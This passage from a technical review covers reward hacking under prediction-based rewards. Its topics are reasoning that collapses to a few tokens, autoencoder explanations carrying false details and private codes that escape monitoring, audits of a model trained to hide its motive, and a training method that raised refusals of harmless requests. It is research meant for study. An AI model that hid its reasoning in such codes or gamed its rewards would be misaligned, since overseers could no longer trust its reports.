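so longer reasoning lowers the result even if the prediction doesn't improve. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning leave an average loss of 1.0 nat, and 1,000 tokens leave a worse loss of 1.3. The adjusted perplexities are 1.20 and 1.18, and the longer, less helpful reasoning ranks first. An extra reward for efficiency doesn't fix this, because a response earns it only by being both shorter and better on the adjusted measure. This follows from the formula, and it doesn't establish that any policy trained with *NOVER* padded its reasoning.

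Reasoning also affects only a few of the words in a long answer. If it lowers the prediction loss on 5 out of 100 tokens by 1 nat each, the average improves by only 0.05 nats, and small changes in the loss on other tokens can hide that. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) gives more weight to the reference tokens whose predictions vary most from one chain of thought to another. In a simulation, this reward tracked the tokens that depend on reasoning much better than a plain average did, especially when they made up less than 10% of the answer. But predictions can also vary with the style of the chain of thought. If some chains are formal and others chatty, the predictor's probability for a formal opening word will vary, and the method will give that word extra weight.

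### Reasoning that disappears

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained on two datasets of long answers that no program could check, mathematical proofs (NuminaProof) and responses to general instructions (Alpaca). Each cell of the table gives the perplexity of the reference answer after training, then the average length of the chain of thought in tokens.

| Reward | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
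|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Average probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
| Average log-probability | 3.06 / 9 | 2.78 / 9 | 2.57 / 14 | 2.44 / 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |
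| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

The 5 tokens in the last row are formatting, so a 9-token chain of thought contains almost no reasoning. On proofs, the policy kept its reasoning under the probability reward only because it learned nothing from that reward. Training with any of the other rewards gave almost exactly the same perplexity as fine-tuning without reasoning.

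The direction of the change was visible before training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues generated 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 problems. Within a given problem, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, on both proofs and MATH. The within-problem link is the relevant one because training compares chains of thought for the same problem. When the researchers pooled all the proof problems, the link almost vanished. On MATH, the link was slightly positive when they used plain probability instead, and training with that reward didn't shorten the reasoning.

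The original models also predicted a reference answer better directly after the question than after a chain of thought. The training methods in this study train both the reasoning and the answer prediction, so the policy can lower its loss quickly by learning to answer immediately. RLP trains only the thoughts, which may help preserve its reasoning, but neither team isolated the effect of this difference.

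Three remedies preserved some of the reasoning's length but did not improve the result. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for reasoning below a set length, with thresholds from 100 to 500 tokens, both lowered the log-probability of the reference. For the third remedy, the researchers first trained the model to predict answers that followed its own chains of thought. Reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of fine-tuning without reasoning.

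### Is short reasoning a hack?

Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the reward was for. If the aim was to predict the reference text, the policy behaved as intended, since it dropped reasoning that made its predictions worse and matched the best alternative in the study. If the aim was a model that reasons about proofs, the result fits the definition of reward hacking, because the reward rose while the intended behaviour disappeared.

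Short reasoning makes sense when these rewards score long texts. When predicting the tenth line of a proof, the predictor already has the first nine as the author wrote them, so the reference supplies most of the reasoning. Suppose a thought makes 5 key tokens of a 300-token proof easier to predict by 1 nat each, but makes each of the other 295 harder by 0.05 nats because it separates the question from the proof. The thought gains 5 nats and loses 14.75, which lowers the reward by 9.75. A short answer such as "42" contains no working, so the thought has to supply all of it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a long answer gives the model time to reason inside its own layers.

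Reasoning can also disappear before the policy has learned to do it well. On the short mathematics problems, log-probability rewards shortened the chains of thought at first too, but the length later recovered, and accuracy ended about three times as high as without reasoning. A policy that writes 5-token thoughts about proofs may never recover in this way, because it no longer produces longer thoughts for training to reinforce. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that in an earlier study, JEPO was trained for roughly ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and eventually did better on long answers than fine-tuning without reasoning. This suggests that dropping the reasoning is the best response early in training, but that there may be a better one.

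Learning to reason briefly could also hurt performance on other tasks. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited completions to 64 tokens, their model's average score on mathematics and science benchmarks fell to 11.5%, from 34.0% before training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it rose to 42.2%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report only how well their models trained on proofs predict the reference and how long they reason, which doesn't show whether the models can still write a correct proof of their own.

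## Rewarding descriptions that another model can decode

Unlike in the reasoning methods, the policy in a natural language autoencoder sees the target before writing, because its task is to describe the target in words. A second model tries to reproduce the target from the description, and the policy's reward rises as the second model's error falls.

The target is an activation of a language model, here the whole list of numbers, often several thousand, that the model computes for one token at one layer. Activations encode much of the information a model has extracted from a text, but people can't read them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at the AI company Anthropic to help auditors find information that a model represents internally but has not included in its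 output. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

### Training the writer and the reader

The method starts from three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer is the policy and writes the descriptions, which the researchers call explanations. The reconstructor is the predictor. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the target model on some text and take the activation h at one token, typically from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Scale h to length 1.
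2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt in which h replaces the numbers that would normally represent one word. The verbalizer writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It outputs a vector R(z).
4. Update both models to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict h from z. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it samples its words, and gradients can't pass through sampling. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as its reward. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO to compare several explanations of the same activation. The verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as fixed, but the reconstructor is updated in the same step, so a slightly different reconstructor scores the next explanations.

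The researchers report progress as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

A reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always outputs the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The score is the information gain divided by the baseline error, so if the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the verbalizer and reconstructor together reach 0.15, they score 0.7. The verbalizer can't manipulate the baseline, which depends only on the activations.

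Training that started from plain copies of the target model was unstable. The verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became unreadable while the share explained went up, which is an observed case of reward hacking if the aim is readable text.

The researchers therefore added a warm start, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read a text up to some token and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer then learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start alone, the share explained was about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount.

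Training also includes a KL penalty, with the warm-started verbalizer as the reference model (Šekrst and Geld, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

### What the reward leaves out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require an explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. By a rough calculation, 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 3,100 bits. A standard result in information theory implies that this is enough to explain 70% of the variance of 3,584 independent, normally distributed numbers, which is as many as there are in an activation of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two models that shared a suitable code could therefore score as well as a trained autoencoder without writing any sensible English.

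The KL penalty makes such codes unlikely but does not make the text true. As with the certainty rewards, the best policy under the penalty weights each output's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If two explanations lead a fixed reconstructor to equally good reconstructions, they get the same factor, so training does not change their relative probability from the warm start. For example, if the warm-started verbalizer names the wrong king twice as often as the right one, and the reconstructor outputs nearly the same vector for either name, the trained verbalizer will also name the wrong king about twice as often.

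A description with a false detail can even earn a higher reward than a vague but true one. For example, if each activation were a single number, a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty might produce an activation of 10. The reconstructor might output 5 for "a history text" and 11 for a description that names a Joseon king. If the text doesn't mention that king, the second description is false, but its squared error is only 1, compared with 25 for the true one.

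Training the two models together adds another problem, because the reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes. Suppose the verbalizer happens to mention rain slightly more often when the text is a complaint. The reconstructor learns to treat rain as a sign of a complaint, so mentioning rain now improves the reconstruction of complaints, and the verbalizer does it more. Neither model's update penalises mentioning rain when the text contains none, so "rain" becomes a code for "complaint" that a human reader would take literally.

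### What happened during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for three Claude models and tested the explanations in five settings where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores rose with the share of variance explained, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's explanations rose from 83% to 86%. The tests show that the explanations became more informative, but not that these tasks require the method, since a model given the original text would probably do well on all of them.

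Explanations can become less useful even as the reconstruction reward rises. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Every test score improved sharply over the first 100 iterations. After that, the reward kept rising, but the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible technique behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem, and less useful for dating a passage of prose. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced information useful to auditors with information that helped reconstruction more.

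False claims about the text were common in the explanations for the Claude models, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Most of these claims fit the text's theme. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source of that kind that the text did not mention. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general subject rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

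The researchers deleted claims one at a time to find out which ones mattered for reconstruction. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. However, the results for individual texts were too noisy for the reconstructor to work as a fact checker. Šekrst and Geld argue from this ordering that the reward tracks how close a claim is to the subject, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closer. The flat rate of false claims fits that reading, and it is also what the KL penalty should produce for claims that hardly affect the reconstruction.

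Writing quality fell steadily during training. The reconstruction objective may not be the only cause, because the researchers had also applied a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward. In informal experiments without the logarithm, the writing was substantially better at the same share of variance explained.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden encoding by rewriting the explanations without changing their meaning and measuring how much worse the reconstructions became. The losses were small and did not grow over training. Rewrites that removed content caused larger losses, as expected. The researchers still think enough further training would likely produce hidden encoding.

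### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation that contains two claims. The first is that the state occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words might be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. The second claim could then be true, false or absent without changing the reward. Checking whether it is true would require a test of the model's behaviour, such as changing the state and seeing whether the model still softens bad news.

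They offer an argument but no new experiments. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a closely related prediction on a published autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using explanations of activations from 40 real conversations. For each one, Denamganaï gave the reconstructor the real explanation and up to eight alternatives, one at a time, and scored each by how closely the output matched the true activation. This is a generous test, since a human auditor can't compare anything with the true activation.

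| Rival | How often the real explanation scored higher |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same explanation with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| Same explanation with one word swapped mechanically | 48–51% |

The result for false claims comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes chance. In one case, the rival explanation differed from the original only in having "copyright" instead of "trademark". Denamganaï could still pick out the matching activation from 40 candidates 94.9% of the time using the falsified explanations, compared with 95.0% using the originals.

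One false claim barely lowers the reward because it adds little to the error already present. An unedited explanation already produces a vector 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word turns that vector by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error, so the total error becomes roughly √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2·cos(angle), so the false claim lowers the verbalizer's reward by about 0.0008. Using the explanation of a different conversation adds 24 degrees of error and lowers the reward by about 0.46. GRPO compares explanations that differ in many ways at once, and those differences will usually outweigh a penalty of 0.0008.

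Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, which is doubtful because they often contain false details. If the original claim was false, replacing it with another false claim leaves no right answer. But this can't easily explain the whole result. A perfect judge that chose correctly in every fair comparison and in half of the rest would score 60% only if about 80% of the claims that were altered had been false to begin with.

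Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims on a published autoencoder for a similar Qwen model. The explanations as a whole scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then reversed each claim in turn. The score fell by more than a set threshold for 1.6% to 4.2% of claims, depending on the threshold.

These figures are lower bounds, because in a control the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the middle figure of 2.1% becomes about 7.5%, which is still low. Simple decoders trained directly on the activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. Many details may therefore be guesses about information that is barely present in the activation, and rewarding better reconstruction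 can't make those guesses accurate.

### False details that help the reconstructor

A false detail is a private code if the reconstructor relies on it, and noise if it doesn't affect the reconstruction. Dingeto looked for such codes in an artificial setting, where small models read stories and marketplace scenes built from templates. Dingeto knew the true content of every blank in the templates, and so could compare how often the reconstruction depended on a stated word with how often the word was true.

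Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. In the affected blanks, the share of words the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. One code used a blank for content the target model had not yet read. The activation could not have contained that content, so the pair was using the blank to transmit something else.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the pair's output. Dependence on the coded words fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while dependence on true words persisted. If the new reconstructor were simply weaker, dependence on both kinds of words should have fallen, so this is good evidence that the codes were private to the pair. The pairs had also started with supervised training on correct descriptions, which suggests that such training alone does not prevent codes.

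No one has found such codes in the larger autoencoders, but the usual check can miss some of them. Denamganaï had another model reword 60 explanations while keeping their meaning. The typical rewording did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting the explanation of a different conversation, while scrambling the word order did 15.2% as much. This makes a code based on particular word choices unlikely. But a rewrite that preserves meaning also preserves false claims. If "rain" has come to stand for a complaint, rewording it as "wet weather" may work just as well. The checks by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the same limitation, because their rewrites also kept false details. Dingeto's test with an independent reconstructor can detect this kind of code, but no one has yet reported using it on the Claude autoencoders.

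### Rewriting the input text

A verbalizer could also earn a high reward by repeating the text that produced the activation. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's early layers, so it could compute much of the same activation from the same words. The explanation would then be accurate, but an auditor would learn nothing new from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations quoted some sentences word for word, though quotation didn't dominate. The explanations couldn't copy everything, because they were limited to under 500 tokens and the texts were longer. But copying a little may be enough for reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it explained 64% of the variance. An autoencoder whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens explained about 80%. Its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive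 tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Giving the verbalizer more information therefore led it to copy more, although its scores on the auditing tests did not fall much.

The best evidence that explanations contain information that isn't in the text comes from models fine-tuned to conceal a word. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four base models, one to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave all three copies the same prompt, which contained none of the words, and applied the original verbalizer without retraining it. Where the text was identical, explanations mentioned the copy's own concealed word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that only rewrote the text would have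 mentioned all three words equally often.

Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with unmodified models. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period. It did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the writer's text, under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. So the explanations can contain information that the model has but does not report when asked, though they may still reveal little about how the model uses it.

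### Rewarding true claims

The obvious fix is to reward claims for being true or for contributing to the reconstruction. Dingeto tried rewarding contribution to the reconstruction, both by training on selected explanations and with GRPO. Both methods raised the measured reward, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. This is another case of reward hacking observed in training, in which the verbalizer merged and repackaged its sentences and so changed the units that the reward counted.

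Bazzani and Mossing used a stronger language model as a judge. It read the original text and several possible continuations, then scored each explanation s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. Training added β(s − 5)/4 to the reconstruction reward, with β chosen so that the judge's score accounted for about half of the variation in reward. After 500 ordinary iterations, they trained with the judge for 50 more. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the explanations became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations.

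They kept this phase short because penalising false claims throughout training had made the explanations vague. For a text about a Korean language event with prizes from Cornell, the standard verbalizer invented a club at Loyola Chicago, while one penalised for false claims from the start described an event in a "likely university setting". If, for example, a true detail earns 1 point and a false one loses 1, a detail with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average, so the verbalizer scores higher by leaving it out. Even the short phase raised a measure of vagueness from 3.2 to 3.6.

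The judge also can't check claims about the target model's own reasoning, and it is instructed to neither reward nor penalize them. The verbalizer therefore learns to be more careful in its claims about the text, which an auditor can already read. It may or may not become more careful in its claims about hidden motives.

### Changing the target model

Dingeto proposes training the target model instead, with a method called RECAP. Simple linear predictors attached to an inner layer have to recover chosen facts, such as which words appeared in the recent text. The target model minimises

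language-modelling loss + w · loss of the added predictors

so its activations keep those facts in a form that is easy to read, with w setting how much this matters. In the template experiments, new verbalizers trained on the altered models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained language model. The table compares the model with and without RECAP. A probe is a simple decoder fitted to the activations afterwards. Its score is the probability that it ranks a true claim above a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

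| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stated words that were true | 6% | 44% |
| Probe's score on the verbalizer's claims | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Probe's score on lies chosen to keep reconstruction high | 0.51 | 0.95 |

With RECAP, an auditor could use the probe to catch false claims, but the explanations were still unreliable because more than half of the stated words were false. The last row shows why the auditor can't use the reconstruction score instead. An adversary replacing a true word with a false one could choose the false word to avoid about 87% of the usual loss in reconstruction, yet the probe still caught most of the lies in the RECAP model.

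The protection covers only facts that the designers chose in advance. On words outside that set, the probe did no better with RECAP than without it. If the added predictors are removed, the facts become harder to decode within a few hundred steps of further training. When the targets were 512 words, most of them absent from any given text, the added predictors at first achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent", and a new probe could recover nothing. Giving rare and common outcomes equal weight fixed this. An activation can also store a fact that the model never uses, so even a verified claim about the activation's contents may not explain what the model did.

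### What auditors have found

The autoencoders have nevertheless helped with real investigations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The autoencoders' explanations mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, as though the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples. Because the training data confirmed the hypothesis, any wrong details in the explanations hardly matter here.

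Researchers can also use explanations to change what a model writes. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to refer to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The result shows that the described content affects what the model writes, although Šekrst and Geld note that such edits don't prove that the original activation played the role the explanation gave it.

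Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in preference reward models and to hide this. An automated auditor then tried to find the hidden motive without access to the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. At a success rate of 13%, five independent audits would have about a 50% chance of finding the motive at least once, but this helps only if someone can tell the correct answer from the wrong ones.

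The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced explanations that mentioned some of the model's specific biases but not their common cause. In addition, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on documents describing the reward-model flaws. Its weights therefore contained relevant knowledge, as they would in an audit of a real model, so a correct explanation may not have come entirely from the activation.

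The findings about whether models know they are being tested are harder to confirm. Explanations suggested such awareness in 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified (a set of software tasks), and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Claude did not mention being tested in the destructive coding runs. The rate also changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing.

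The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. The researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of 50 sampled explanations suggested it. If each explanation had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 22% of transcripts would qualify through false alarms alone. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are much rarer than that in ordinary text, but test questions have their own style and may trigger more of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

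Šekrst and Geld object that a state that responded only to artificial wording or a benchmark's format would react to the same changes in the same way. The experiments show that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it is a belief about being tested. Auditors can correct a wrong explanation of the Russian answers by looking at the training data, but they may have no comparable record to check for a suspected hidden belief.

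## When the policy can change what is being predicted

A model's behaviour is easier to check than a hidden belief, because anyone with access to the model can run it and see what it does. Researchers therefore often judge an explanation by its simulatability, which is how well it lets someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. When simulatability is rewarded, the policy may be able to increase its reward either by describing its behaviour more accurately or by behaving in a way that is easier to describe. It has a similar choice when the prediction target is a user's reply, or an event that depends on how people react to a forecast.

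### Rewarding a model for doing what it says

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) at MIT rewarded a language model when its stated rules agreed with its conduct. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the policy how it handles a type of request, such as requests that involve discrimination. It writes a rule.
2. In a separate conversation, give the policy a request of that type. It writes a response without seeing the rule.
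3. Score how well the rule and the response agree.
4. Compare several rules against the same response, or several responses against the same rule, and update the policy in the manner of GRPO.

Explanation training updates only the rules, behaviour training updates only the responses, and mixed training updates both.

The researchers first tried explanation training on a task where they could measure agreement exactly. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and to state the bias of 50 of them. For 40 of the other coins, they then rewarded each stated bias with the log-probability per flip that it gave to the model's own flips. They measured the match with R², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than always naming the average bias. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on those 40 coins. It reached 0.64 on the ten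 coins left out of this training, about the same as for a model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins directly.

This reward works because the flips stay fixed, so the best bias to state is the actual share of heads. Pres and colleagues also added a penalty to keep the flips from drifting. The same formula would fail in behaviour training, which they did not try on the coins. Suppose the model states a bias of 70% heads. Flips that match this bias earn an average of −0.61 nats each, but flips that are all heads earn −0.36 each. A policy trained on this reward would therefore write only heads, which makes the statement false. If it could change the statement too, it could state 100% heads, write only heads and earn 0, the highest possible reward.

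### Rules that agree with almost anything

In the main experiment, which was about safety, the policy had to state rules for ten types of sensitive request and then respond to examples of them. A rule in plain English doesn't assign an exact probability to a response, so Pres and colleagues used a jury to judge whether each response followed the rule. The jurors were eight copies of the original Llama model, each instructed to take a different ethical stance. The reward was the average probability they gave to "yes".

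A model that claims to refuse every request, and does, is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues expected this solution. To prevent it, they added a reward during behaviour training for engaging with a request unless the stated rule called for refusal, and they kept training the model on ordinary instructions. They don't report that any model learned to refuse everything.

They did observe a different collapse, in which models often ended up stating the same principle, "be safe", for every type of request. Almost any response fits that rule under some reading of "safe", so an auditor can predict very little from it. The researchers responded by making the request types broader and less overlapping, and by asking for concrete criteria, including what the model would refuse and when. The jury was a further safeguard, since jurors with opposed ethical views should interpret a vague rule differently.

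Even with these changes, the jurors checked only whether a response complied with a rule, and a response can comply with a rule that has nothing to do with it. Pres and colleagues had tried asking jurors how probable the response was under the rule, but the answers varied too little to train on. They call the switch to compliance their biggest limitation, and the problem appears in their published examples. One user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant final control over which projects to prioritise. The original model wrote the policy, and none of the eight jurors judged that this followed its stated rule. After explanation training, the model still wrote the policy, but its stated rule for questions about AI identity and control was now that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe suicide methods. All eight jurors voted "yes", although their instructions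 told them to reject irrelevant rules.

The model was asked how it handles requests about human control over AI, and the new rule doesn't answer that question. The rule may well be true, and a careful reader could infer from it that the model will do almost anything milder.

Narrow rules also affect one of the paper's main results. Pres and colleagues gave each rule to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to write requests that the policy would refuse according to the rule. The policy refused 36% of them before explanation training and 92% afterwards. The rules had become more accurate, but they also determined how hard the test was. If a rule names only extreme harms, the requests written from it will tend to be ones that any safety-trained model refuses. For example, when a trained rule excluded instructions for identity theft, Gemini asked how to obtain a stranger's Social Security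 number.

The method helped much less with Qwen3-8B, which complied with most requests from the start. The jurors were nearly unanimous before training began because vague and specific rules both fit a model that rarely refused. The reward was therefore high even though the rules gave little indication of which requests the model would refuse, and predictions based on them improved only modestly.

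### Normalised simulatability gain

To test whether a rule really helps someone predict the model, Pres and colleagues used a measure from earlier work called normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If a predictor is right 80% of the time without an explanation and 90% with one, the gain is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. An explanation that misleads the predictor has a negative gain.

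For this test, Gemini wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted whether the policy would refuse each one, with and without the policy's rule. The table also gives the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The accuracy with the rule is calculated from the accuracy without it and the gain. This assumes that both figures come from the same 400 requests, which the paper implies by calling the accuracy without the rule the baseline for the gain.

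| Training | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Normalised gain | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 70.6% | −0.09 | 15% |
| Behaviour | 78.5% | 72.3% | −0.29 | 0.5% |
| Explanations | 73.2% | 94.9% | 0.81 | not compared here |

Behaviour training made the policy easier to predict, even for someone who had not read its rule. Accuracy with the rule also rose by 1.7 percentage points, although the normalised gain fell. That rise is about seven requests out of 400 and may be chance, but there is no sign that readers of the rule became worse at predicting the model.

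Most of the fall in the gain comes from the numerator. Reading the rule made the predictor 2.4 points worse before training and 6.2 points worse afterwards. With the original denominator, the gain would have fallen from −0.09 to −0.23, and the smaller denominator lowered it further to −0.29. The rules had therefore become more misleading relative to what a predictor could guess without them. Pres and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved towards a generic safe default, which its vague rules didn't describe any better than before. They add that the measure was designed for cases where behaviour stays fixed.

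More predictable behavior can still be useful. The same training reduced successful attacks from 15% to 0.5%, which may matter more to someone deploying the model than how well it describes itself. However, the model refused 10% of harmless requests after training, up from 1% or 3% (the paper states the first figure in one place and implies the second in another). Mixed training was a compromise, with a gain of 0.66, successful attacks at 3.5% and refusals of harmless requests at 7%.

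The predictability did not depend on the stated rules either. In a comparison run with no rule, the researchers rewarded responses that the model judged to fit its own values. Accuracy without an explanation rose to 81.5%, higher than with behaviour training.

If the normalised gain itself became the reward, the policy could raise it by following a rule that makes its behaviour harder to predict for someone who doesn't know the rule. Suppose a model refuses every request with an even number of words, and states this rule. Someone who doesn't know the rule will correctly predict whether the model refuses about half the time, while someone who knows it will always be right, so the gain is 1. Information-gain rewards have a similar baseline problem, but here the policy can worsen the baseline by changing its behaviour. This exploit follows from the formula. Pres and colleagues did not observe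 it, because they used the gain only for evaluation.

### Keeping the behaviour fixed

Another approach is to reward better explanations while discouraging changes in what they describe. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies this approach to reasoning. People often read a model's chain of thought to learn why it gave an answer, but the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. For example, a model might choose B because the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured B, and then give a purely scientific justification.

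Their method works on pairs of prompts, one with a cue such as the professor's opinion and one without it:

1. The policy answers both prompts.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the prompt with the cue, the policy's reasoning and its answer. It then predicts how the policy answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the policy rewrites its own reasoning to acknowledge the influence of the cue, and the simulator checks the new version.
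4. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

The simulator also makes a prediction from the answer alone. Training weights examples differently depending on whether the reasoning improved that prediction or made it worse.

The policy could make the simulator's predictions correct by changing how it answers prompts without the cue. To discourage this, Hase and Potts added many of the policy's existing answers to those prompts to the training data. The policy could also stop following cues, so that its answers with and without the cue always matched. That would often be welcome, but it would not make the policy's reasoning more candid. Hase and Potts are trying to get the policy to show in its reasoning when it has relied on a cue, not to ignore cues.

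On gpt-oss-120b, the method raised the simulator's score for detecting the influence of cues by 35 points. The score combines how often the simulator detects real influence with how often it correctly reports none, so a simulator that always answered "no influence" would score 0. The improvement did not carry over to cues against an answer rather than for it.

Accuracy rose much less, by 2 points, on a broader test in which a language model wrote varied follow-up questions. Hase and Potts had kept questions on which the simulator and the policy disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator could not succeed by giving its own answer.

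That precaution matters because a model's reasoning can help a simulator without containing information specific to that model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how much a model's reasoning on one question about a passage helped a judge predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised exact matches by 24.0 percentage points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage or the task. A policy rewarded for this kind of gain could score well with reasoning that summarises the passage clearly but contains little information about the policy itself.

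### Explanations that mislead strong predictors

The value of an explanation also depends on who reads it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator to find out why models behaved unexpectedly. The investigator edited prompts and measured how often the behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

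Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations like the investigator's, then tested whether these explanations helped other models (the simulators) predict the effects of further edits. The explanations helped weak simulators, but they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and these misled strong simulators. This was not reward hacking, because the models learned by imitating written explanations and received no reward from a predictor.

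The same explanation can help a weak simulator and harm a strong one. If an explanation points to the right prediction 70% of the time, a simulator that would otherwise be right 60% of the time gains 10 percentage points by following it, while one that would otherwise be right 80% of the time loses 10. A reward based on the weak simulator would therefore reinforce an explanation that makes the strong one less accurate. The jurors in *Self-CTRL* were 8-billion-parameter models, and Pres and colleagues say that larger models would probably help.

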